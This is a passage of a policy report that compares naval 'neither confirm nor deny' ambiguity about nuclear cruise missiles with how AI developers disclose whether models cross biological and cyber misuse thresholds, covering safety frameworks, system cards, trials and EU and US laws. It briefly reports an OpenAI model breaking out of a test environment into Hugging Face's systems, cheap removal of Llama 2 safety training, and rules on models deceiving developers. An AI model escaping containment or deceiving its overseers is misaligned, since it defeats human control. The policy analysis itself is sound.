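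That answer depends on the commander treating each submarine as having, say, a 20 percent chance of being nuclear-armed. People under pressure may not reason this way. During the Cuban missile crisis, American leaders assumed, on little direct evidence, that two types of Soviet aircraft had nuclear weapons, but they treated the cruise missiles as conventional. They should have remained unsure in both cases.

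Acton recommends that the United States, Russia and China tell one another which types of missile and aircraft are nuclear, conventional or both. The three governments could also privately discuss any visible differences between the nuclear and conventional versions. These disclosures would not reveal which submarine had nuclear missiles aboard, so they would not conflict with NCND, but they would not help the Chinese commander much either.

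Acton also suggests assuring an adversary during an operation that the weapons involved are conventional. This could help, but the adversary might not believe it. In 2017 North Korea described exercises by American B-1B bombers as nuclear bombing drills, although the B-1B had lost its nuclear role in 1994 and the Air Force had later modified the aircraft so they could not carry nuclear weapons.

### Experts on the new missile

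In *Future-Proofing U.S. Nuclear Policy*, a study for the think tank New America, Nelson and Kvaratskhelia (2026) tried to find out why experts disagree about the SLCM-N. They interviewed 18 senior specialists, using a list of about 50 questions, and scored the answers on 19 variables. The specialists fell into three groups: supporters of the missile, opponents, and people who thought its effects would depend on circumstances.

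The first two groups disagreed sharply about ambiguity. One supporter called it "a feature, not a bug", and complained that adversaries currently know no Virginia-class submarine carries a nuclear weapon. An opponent replied that ambiguity might sound stabilizing in theory, "but not during a crisis", when people expect the worst. Both sides thought the missile would create doubt, but they disagreed about how a frightened government would react to that doubt.

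In the second stage, participants considered four scenarios for the mid-2030s, which differed in how fast technology was changing and whether other countries saw American nuclear policy as defensive or offensive. In the third, experts gave probabilities for 15 questions about the period to 2035, such as whether China would have more than 1,000 strategic warheads. Nelson and Kvaratskhelia used the answers to judge which scenario was most plausible.

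| Future | Technological change | View of US nuclear policy | Effect of the SLCM-N | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed Deterrence | Steady | Defensive | Small | Increasingly implausible |
| Assertive Stability | Steady | Offensive | Helpful before a war, dangerous during one | Plausible but fragile |
| Adaptive Deterrence | Disruptive | Defensive | Helpful in narrow conditions | Most likely |
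| Technological Coercion | Disruptive | Offensive | Mostly destabilizing | Plausible but unlikely |

The missile is most useful in Assertive Stability, which is not the future the study found most likely. The evidence for this result is fairly weak, and the study is more useful for showing where people disagree than for forecasting. The researchers looked for patterns in the forecasts and did not calculate a probability for each future. The published list of questions includes one of them twice, and two others ask what the participants themselves will believe in 2035. The group assigned to Adaptive Deterrence quickly decided that the missile would be stabilizing and hardly discussed how adversaries might see it, so Nelson and Kvaratskhelia added their own, less favorable reading.

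The specialists broadly agreed that the missile would matter more in Asia than in Europe, where the United States already keeps nuclear bombs. But Open Nuclear Network's *US-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, another study based on expert forecasts, identifies American nuclear deployments in Asia as the clearest factor raising the risk of escalation with China. It still considers nuclear conflict by 2030 unlikely. Nelson and Kvaratskhelia recommend that the Pentagon explain early how it intends to operate the missile, because adversaries may otherwise assume the worst. The Pentagon could do this without saying which submarines carry the missile.

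Andrew Weber, the former Obama administration official, and Trachtenberg had a similar dispute in print. In a December 2025 article, Weber objected to putting the missile on the planned Trump-class battleship. According to Trachtenberg's summary, Weber argued that the United States should answer even a small nuclear attack with overwhelming retaliation, that small nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely, and that an enemy could confuse the new missile with widely used conventional ones.

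Trachtenberg replied in March 2026 that no enemy would believe a threat to answer one small weapon with massive destruction. He also argued that small American nuclear weapons in Europe had helped prevent a war with the Soviet Union. On the risk of confusion, he pointed out that Russia has had thousands of such weapons for decades, many on missiles or aircraft that can also carry conventional ones, and does not seem to find this destabilizing.

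Trachtenberg is persuasive about credibility, since a president might well refuse to risk American cities over a single small attack at sea. But that supports having some limited option, and the United States already has low-yield warheads on Tridents and aircraft. His reply about confusion does not resolve the concern, because Russia's willingness to leave other countries guessing does not show that they will guess correctly. If Peskov and Medvedev meant what they said about Tomahawks, Moscow finds American ambiguity destabilizing.

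Some critics oppose the missile for reasons other than ambiguity. In *Don't Make a Submarine-Launched Cruise Missile a Priority*, Maurer (2025) doubts that the two sides will ever agree about stability and objects instead to the cost of about $10 billion and the burden on a submarine fleet that is already too small.

### Verifiable limits after New START

New START expired on February 5, 2026, and nothing has replaced it. The treaty did not limit sea-launched cruise missiles, but its treatment of the B-52 shows how a government can accept verifiable limits without saying where its weapons are. The United States converted 30 of the bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, told Russia which ones, and left visible differences that Russia could check. Russia could count the bombers that could still carry nuclear weapons, and the United States did not have to reveal whether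 a particular one had any aboard. With the treaty gone, the US Air Force is free to convert the 30 back.

Cruise missiles on submarines are harder to limit. If the nuclear and conventional versions look alike, a treaty could limit both together, but the US Navy would have to give up conventional missiles it uses often. If the treaty limited only nuclear missiles, inspectors would have to find out which were nuclear, and NCND forbids telling them. The governments could instead declare totals, as Washington and Moscow agreed to do in 1991, but neither could check the other's figure. A complete ban on the nuclear version would be somewhat easier to police, because a single nuclear missile on any ship would prove a violation, though inspecting ships would not reveal a stockpile hidden on land.

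The design of the SLCM-N could make this easier or harder. The missile is only at the prototype stage, so the Navy could still ask for a missile and canister that inspectors on shore could easily distinguish from a Tomahawk. This would not help an enemy find the missile once it was inside a submarine. But the design might cost more, and the Navy would have to hide a visibly nuclear canister from satellites and passersby during loading if it wanted to keep its silence.

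Some supporters of the missile hope to trade it away. Some of the specialists whom Nelson and Kvaratskhelia interviewed thought Russia might accept limits on its own shorter-range nuclear weapons in return. Others expected verification to be too difficult, or feared that allies who had come to rely on the missile would feel abandoned.

Trachtenberg dismisses the objection that the SLCM-N would hinder arms control, because America's adversaries reportedly already have nuclear-capable cruise missiles at sea. He is right that the American missile would not create the verification problem. But the US Navy would regain one of its old reasons for keeping inspectors off its ships, and Russia would be unlikely to admit inspectors if the United States did not.

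Experts disagree about whether Russia kept Gorbachev's 1991 promise. Kristensen wrote in 2012 that Russia had taken its shorter-range nuclear weapons off its ships. Trachtenberg says that Russia failed to eliminate them as promised, and points to the nuclear-capable missiles on Russian ships today. These missiles do not prove that Russia broke the promise, because a ship that can carry nuclear missiles may have none aboard.

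## What it means for a model to exceed a misuse threshold

A navy knows whether a warship that can carry nuclear missiles has any aboard, but an AI developer may run many tests and still be unsure whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The misuse thresholds also leave a good deal to the developer's own judgment.

### The published thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI rewrote its counterpart, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, and Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The table compares the wording of these versions.

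| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons, lower level | Higher level | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | CB-2: can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed for a novel weapon | None in the policy's table of thresholds |
| OpenAI | High: gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making a known threat | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does this to many well-defended critical systems without human help |
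| Google DeepMind | Gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |

Anthropic and OpenAI both have separate thresholds for novices who want a known weapon and experts who want a new one. Google DeepMind has a single threshold, which also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

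The companies define some of the vague terms. For OpenAI, severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's CB-2 concerns weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The scenario involves a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs that, without the model's help, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

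Developers also have to decide what to compare the model with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's CB-2 uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If developers compared each new model with whatever was already on sale, each one might seem to add little, even while the models together were making weapons much easier to build.

None of these thresholds specifies how much help counts as "significant" or "meaningful". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. The study graded written commitments, so a company could be more or less careful in practice than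 its score suggests. But outsiders can't tell from the policy alone which test result would put a model over the threshold.

### Rewritten thresholds and consequences

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. In October 2024 it stopped specifying in advance which tests would decide whether a model had exceeded a threshold, and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each one. The company's reason was that fixed tests can miss new dangers or indicate danger too early. That is true, but fixed tests also give outsiders a standard to hold the company to.

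The biggest change came in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow those recommendations if others don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. Some commitments still hold regardless of what competitors do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, notes that one of them is to keep at least the existing protections for models that reach either of the two chemical and biological thresholds.

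Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky is right about what the policy said. But a commitment is most useful when it is hard to keep, and this one changed before it had forced Anthropic to fall behind a less careful rival.

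The other two companies have also made revisions. OpenAI's 2025 rewrite allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind had defined its cyber threshold partly as a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack. The September 2025 version replaced that number with a reference to expected harm.

Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold in May 2026. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, the old wording covered models that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording requires a model to stand in for a world-leading specialist throughout a weapon's development. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a model that speeds up an expert team without replacing the expert it lacks could meet the old wording and not the new one.

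### Three meanings of "dangerous"

When a company declares one of its models dangerous, it might mean that the model could help an attacker if it had no safeguards, that an attacker can get this help from the product on sale, or that the company has decided to apply strict precautions. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Some invented numbers show how far apart the first two can be. Say that 1 percent of novices who try to make a certain pathogen succeed unaided, and 5 percent would succeed with an unrestricted model. If safeguards keep nine out of ten of them from getting any help, the overall success rate is

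$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 1.4\%$$

The model's ability hasn't changed, and neither has the danger from the one attacker in ten who gets through. Thresholds like CB-1 mostly concern the 5 percent figure, but someone deciding whether the product should be on the market also needs the 1.4 percent figure.

Access also depends on who the user is. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. Anthropic restricts access because, as its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page acknowledges, people could misuse models with such capabilities to create cyberattacks or dangerous weapons.

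Safeguards are cheap to remove once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 in computing. A developer therefore learns little about the copies people will run by testing the original model with its refusals intact.

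A developer can change a model's precautions without changing the model. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's filters so that they blocked about 85 percent fewer biology requests, because they had been stopping too much harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company kept the blocks on virology and toxicology. Fable 5 was as capable as before, so anyone who measured its danger by the strictness of its filters would have wrongly concluded that it had become less dangerous.

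A company can also restrict a model that hasn't crossed a threshold. Anthropic limited an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to partners working on cyber defense. According to *Section 1* of an unofficial summary of the model's system card (the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards), Anthropic did this because of the model's hacking abilities, although its scaling policy didn't require it. A list of models over Anthropic's formal thresholds could have left out the danger that worried the company most.

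### Not ruled out

Developers often report that a model is neither over a threshold nor safely under it. Suppose a company defines a threshold as multiplying a novice's chance of success by some number $T$. Its tests can't measure the true multiple exactly, so they give a range from $L$ to $H$. If $H$ is below $T$, the company can rule the threshold out. If $L$ is above $T$, the model has crossed it. If $T$ lies between $L$ and $H$, the company can't tell, and should report the threshold as "not ruled out".

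Real thresholds have no agreed $T$, which makes this harder. It is also easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. One convincing demonstration may be enough to show the ability, but a model may fail a test only because the testers used the wrong prompts, withheld useful software or gave up too soon. Researchers call getting a model's best performance "elicitation". In 2024 Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its own tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts, but it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated the model was low.

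Anthropic reported this in-between status in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its tests included attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, long virology tasks and a task on evading DNA order screening. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored 63 percent on average, against 25 percent for those with only the internet. In the *System card*, Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out the level of help that called for its stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, so it applied them without claiming that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

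In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as High in biology. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but it turned on the safeguards for that level as a precaution. It did the same for cybersecurity when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, saying it could not rule out that the model had reached High.

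Google's reports use an early-warning level, which Google sets below the actual threshold so that staff have time to prepare. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the warning level for cyberattacks, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This finding differs slightly from Anthropic's, because a model can reach the warning level while its developer is still confident that it falls short of the threshold.

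None of the companies had found that its AI could help build bioweapons, though a newspaper could have turned any of these reports into a headline that the company had admitted this. But all of them had seen results worrying enough to report, and Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted the expense of extra safeguards as a result. The reports were evidence of danger, but weaker evidence than a finding that the model had crossed the threshold.

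### The 2026 Claude models

Anthropic's recent system cards are firmer about CB-1 than about CB-2. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" the model as having CB-1 capabilities. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the release, reports that the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to make such weapons. Anthropic judged outright that the next version, Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon.

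Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That might have been enough to cross the threshold under the wording Anthropic replaced in May, which was about assisting teams with expert backing. It wasn't enough under the new wording, because the model still couldn't replace a rare specialist. The revision may have been a sensible attempt to focus on the worst danger, but a reader who saw only "CB-2 not crossed" would have missed that Anthropic thought the model could help well-resourced attackers.

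Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 performed much like Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. Anthropic gave it the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. On cybersecurity, Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities, but it temporarily set the filters stricter than it eventually wants them. The findings about the model's ability are separate from the description of precautions, and both are useful.

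Anthropic again decided that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, fell short of CB-2. One exercise gave expert participants 16 hours to work on stand-ins for weapons research, with the model's help. One task involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results:

- Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage task and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth task thought they could not have finished in time without the model.
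- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- No report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model still cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

The estimated time saved nearly doubled within two months, while the feasibility scores stayed poor. The low scores are reassuring if the danger is a team that lacks good judgment, but less so if the team already has a competent scientist who can throw out the bad ideas and use the model for fast literature searches. The participants' belief that they couldn't have finished alone is weaker evidence than a comparison with a group that had to work without the model.

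Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably didn't reach CB-2, but asks what score would have changed Anthropic's mind and doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. The question is fair because the policy gives no number. Tests like this are also slow to run. An outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that most of the evidence on CB-2 depended on labor-intensive work by people. The reviewers knew of no automated test newer than one from May on designing RNA sequences.

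### Not knowing and not telling

A developer that says it "cannot rule out" that a model exceeds a misuse threshold is disclosing that it has tested the model, that the results were not reassuring, and that it can't yet say more. A reader should think such a model more likely to be dangerous than one whose developer has ruled the threshold out with good tests. The Navy's "we can neither confirm nor deny" sounds a little similar, but it withholds an answer the Navy has. If developers said "cannot rule out" about every model, as the Navy uses its phrase for every ship, the statement would stop being informative.

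A developer can also avoid bad news by testing less, while the Navy can't get rid of a warhead by not looking for it. A company that is silent about a model might therefore have found something alarming, found nothing, or never run the expensive test. If customers assume the worst about every silent company, they will be wrong about some of them, although they could reasonably ask why a rich company doesn't know whether its model is dangerous.

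Even thorough tests can't settle whether a model exceeds a misuse threshold as clearly as an inventory settles whether a warhead is aboard, because a model's usefulness depends on who is using it. A model may be useless to a novice who can't handle a pipette but very useful to a trained virologist. Its abilities can also grow after release, when someone connects it to better software or finds a better way to prompt it.

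### What biology tests can show

Written exams suggest that models became dangerous in biology some time ago. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. Its questions cover practical laboratory problems, often with a picture of an experiment gone wrong. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of the time, got 43.8 percent right. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions matched to their specialties.

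But a model could beat professors on the exam and still be of limited use to a novice in a laboratory. The exam supplies a clear question and a relevant picture, while the novice has to notice that the cells look wrong, describe the problem, recognize a bad answer and then do the next step by hand.

Hong and colleagues tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use AI models or to rely on the internet alone. The participants did real laboratory tasks that together served as a proxy for reverse genetics, which means making a virus from a copy of its genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which participants had AI.

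The main measure was whether a participant completed the core set of tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.759$), and neither were the differences on individual tasks.

This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give most beginners a virologist's skills, but too few people succeeded in either group to show that the models gave no help. A rough calculation from the four and five successes gives a 95 percent range for the effect, from cutting the success rate by nearly four-fifths to almost tripling it. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling.

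Results on the individual tasks suggest some benefit from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, with the largest gap in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent ($p = 0.059$). When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterward, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also probably got further through the intermediate steps. The pooled estimate deserves less weight than the trial's planned main result, but it fits a modest benefit better than a large one.

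The trial gives strong grounds for ruling out a tenfold increase in success with those models, at least for these people and tasks. But if a company had set its threshold at a doubling, the models would remain "not ruled out" even after a trial with 153 people. Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Opus 4 a few weeks before the trial began therefore looks cautious in hindsight, but the trial doesn't show that it was a mistake.

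The result is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Mythos 5.2 came out more than a year after the last participant finished, and a newer model might be better at spotting a beginner's mistake or explaining what to do next. People have also had another year to learn how to use such tools. The trial is still a reason to doubt that high exam scores prove a novice could succeed with a newer model. Because all its participants were novices, it has little bearing on CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams with laboratory experience.

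## Existing duties and proposals to declare dangerous models

No law or voluntary commitment now in force expressly requires an AI developer to tell the public that a particular model has crossed a threshold for catastrophic misuse, though some come close. California requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model. In the European Union (EU), developers must report their most powerful models to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which is supposed to publish a list of them.

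The EU's AI Act and the two state laws in the table are binding. Signing the EU's code of practice is optional and is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the act. The Seoul commitments and the White House accord are promises without legal force.

| Rule | Trigger | What the developer must say | Audience | Timing | Penalty for a false or missing statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
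| EU AI Act, Article 52 | "High-impact capabilities", presumed above $10^{25}$ training operations | That the model meets the condition, with evidence | European Commission, which must publish a list | Within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that the model will | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Same as the act, for companies that sign | Full report on risks, tests and safeguards | The Commission's AI Office; sometimes a summary for the public | Normally by the time the model goes on the market | None of its own, but the Commission can enforce the act |
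| California's SB 53 | More than $10^{26}$ training operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Its thresholds, and a summary of its risk assessments and their results | Public; a state office for risks from internal use | At or before release; every three months for internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Nearly the same as California | Public; a state office for risks from internal use | Same as California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
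| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Risk thresholds that each company sets | How it is carrying out the commitments | Public, with more detail for governments | No deadline for individual models | None |
| White House accord, 2026 | Training and deploying frontier models | A roadmap for safety controls | Public for the roadmap; the company's board for audit findings | Roadmap by December 31, 2026 | None |

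### Computing power as a trigger

The European, Californian and New York rules depend mainly on how much computing a developer used for training. Engineers estimate the number of arithmetic operations, $C$, as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about $10^{25}$ operations, which is the European line. A model with ten times as many weights, trained on the same text, would be at the American line of $10^{26}$.

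A developer can do this calculation before training starts, without running any biology tests. But the total doesn't show whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computing. The rules also cover only general-purpose models, so a specialized model that designs viral genomes could fall outside all of them, even if it would be more useful to an attacker than a chatbot. The European Commission says that its threshold is under review.

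### The European list

The EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations has them, but a developer can argue in its notice that its model is an exception. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can also designate a model that nobody reported.

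Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of such models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not seem to have published the list. The European Commission's *Article 52* page, in its official guide to the act, includes this requirement but does not link to a list.

When the list appears, it will name models publicly, but a listed model won't necessarily be over a misuse threshold. A model could qualify by being excellent at law, mathematics and programming, even if it were very bad at virology. The list would presumably include every large developer's leading models, so a reader could not use it to tell which models might help someone make a pathogen.

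The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). On August 24 its AI Office sent developers their first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that developers whose models pose systemic risk got additional questions about the duties that come with that status. So the office evidently has at least a working idea of which models belong on the list.

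Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, says that more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, received the letters, but that the Commission did not publish all the names. It mainly argues that the act may not cover models still in development, because the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. It gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment in the summer of 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

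Article 52 partly supports the opposite view. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model *will* meet the condition, and it could easily learn this months before release. That timing would make little sense if the duty began only with a sale. Still, a company that never intends to sell a model could argue that it has no duty to notify the Commission.

The code of practice deals with misuse more directly. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and of cyberattacks, define levels of risk, and explain in a report to the AI Office why they consider a model safe enough to release. The office should be able to learn from that report if a model has crossed one of the company's misuse thresholds. The public gets a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks,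 and the company can remove sensitive details. Meta refused to sign the code.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and then rewrote it to follow California's law closely. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill for that rewrite as introduced in January, shows how the two laws work.

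The bill requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework explaining how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The bill excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model like those the bill covers. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answers.

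When or before it releases a new model, the developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

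The bill also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This exemption is sensible because test results are so uncertain.

In New York, a large developer sends a state office a summary of the risks from using its models inside the company, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, although the office may share them with other agencies. California has a similar arrangement with its emergency services office.

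Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. These incidents include injuries after someone steals a model's weights, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Discovering that a model could help make a biological weapon does not count. A developer could make that discovery in March, keep the model for its own staff, and tell the state only in its next quarterly summary.

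### Ability as a trigger

The Seoul commitments are based on what a model can do and how well the company can control it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate precautions, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to be open about how they did this, unless openness would increase the risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. Many later published safety frameworks. But they did not promise to announce when a model reaches a threshold. Because the thresholds are for the risk that remains after precautions, a model with dangerous abilities and strong safeguards might never reach one.

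The US government has its own classified trigger based on ability. Executive Order 14409, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to develop secret tests of AI models' skill at cyberattack and defense. The director of the National Security Agency decides how well a model must perform to become a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer a model for this assessment and give the government access for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order bars using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

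The order does not provide for telling the public which models are covered. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, pointed out that the order did not make clear how much of the criteria would become public. In August the White House announced that the framework for these reviews was complete. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Of all these arrangements, this is the most like naval silence, because the government may know that a particular model has dangerous abilities while the public knows only that such a category exists.

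The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, also addresses misuse. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models' abilities, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

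The accord originally had no dates. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed in December to have the internal team and the auditor in place, and to announce a roadmap for their technical controls, by the end of that month. They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027, and aim to have the board committee hold its first review by the same day. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it does not require companies to publish any of the auditor's findings.

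### Whether any rule forces a public admission

The Californian and New York laws could sometimes require such a declaration indirectly. Suppose a company's framework includes a threshold for biological weapons, and its tests show that a new model exceeds it. If the company releases the model anyway with extra safeguards, it must publish a summary of the test results. A summary that left out the most important result would probably be misleading, so in practice the company would have to name the model and admit that it had crossed the threshold.

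The company has several ways to avoid that position, though. It sets the threshold itself and can revise it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. It also interprets the tests, so it may honestly report that it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, or that it is treating the model as if it has. It may be able to redact part of the finding on grounds of public safety. It doesn't have to publish a report on a model it doesn't release.

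Neither state sets its own misuse threshold, so the law can require two companies with equally dangerous models to publish quite different things if one company set a lower threshold than the other. Anthropic's statement that it would treat Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities is about as close to a public declaration as these laws are likely to produce, and Anthropic was already making such statements before either law took effect.

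### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the programming model that it was treating as High in cybersecurity, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that the release had violated SB 53. The argument went roughly like this:

1. OpenAI's framework required a model that was High in cybersecurity to have safeguards against its own misbehavior, such as deceiving its operators, as well as against misuse.
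2. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without those additional safeguards.
3. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework.
4. So OpenAI broke the law.

OpenAI disputed the first premise. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the additional safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

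The reply might be right about what OpenAI intended, but it is an awkward defense because OpenAI wrote the framework and outsiders could only go by the published words. OpenAI also had no definitive test of long-term autonomy and relied on substitutes. It accepted this imperfect evidence as enough to leave the safeguards off, although it had treated uncertainty about cybersecurity as a reason to apply them. The substitute tests may have been convincing enough to justify the difference, but a watchdog had no way to tell.

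The good-faith exception might not help OpenAI either. It applies to a developer's statements about its risks and compliance, whereas the complaint was that OpenAI had failed to do what its framework required. When Fortune asked about the allegation, the California attorney general's office said it could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed.

The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the High rating. Under a law like SB 53, a company that declares more gives its critics more statements to check its conduct against.

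### Proposals to disclose earlier

The proposals that go furthest would require disclosure when a developer discovers an ability, even if it hasn't released the model. Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo made this case together in Time magazine in October 2024. Ball is a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, and Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. They had been on opposite sides of an earlier California AI safety bill. They argued that the public should be told when a leading company first observes that a model has reached a major new capability, as measured by the company's own safety plan.

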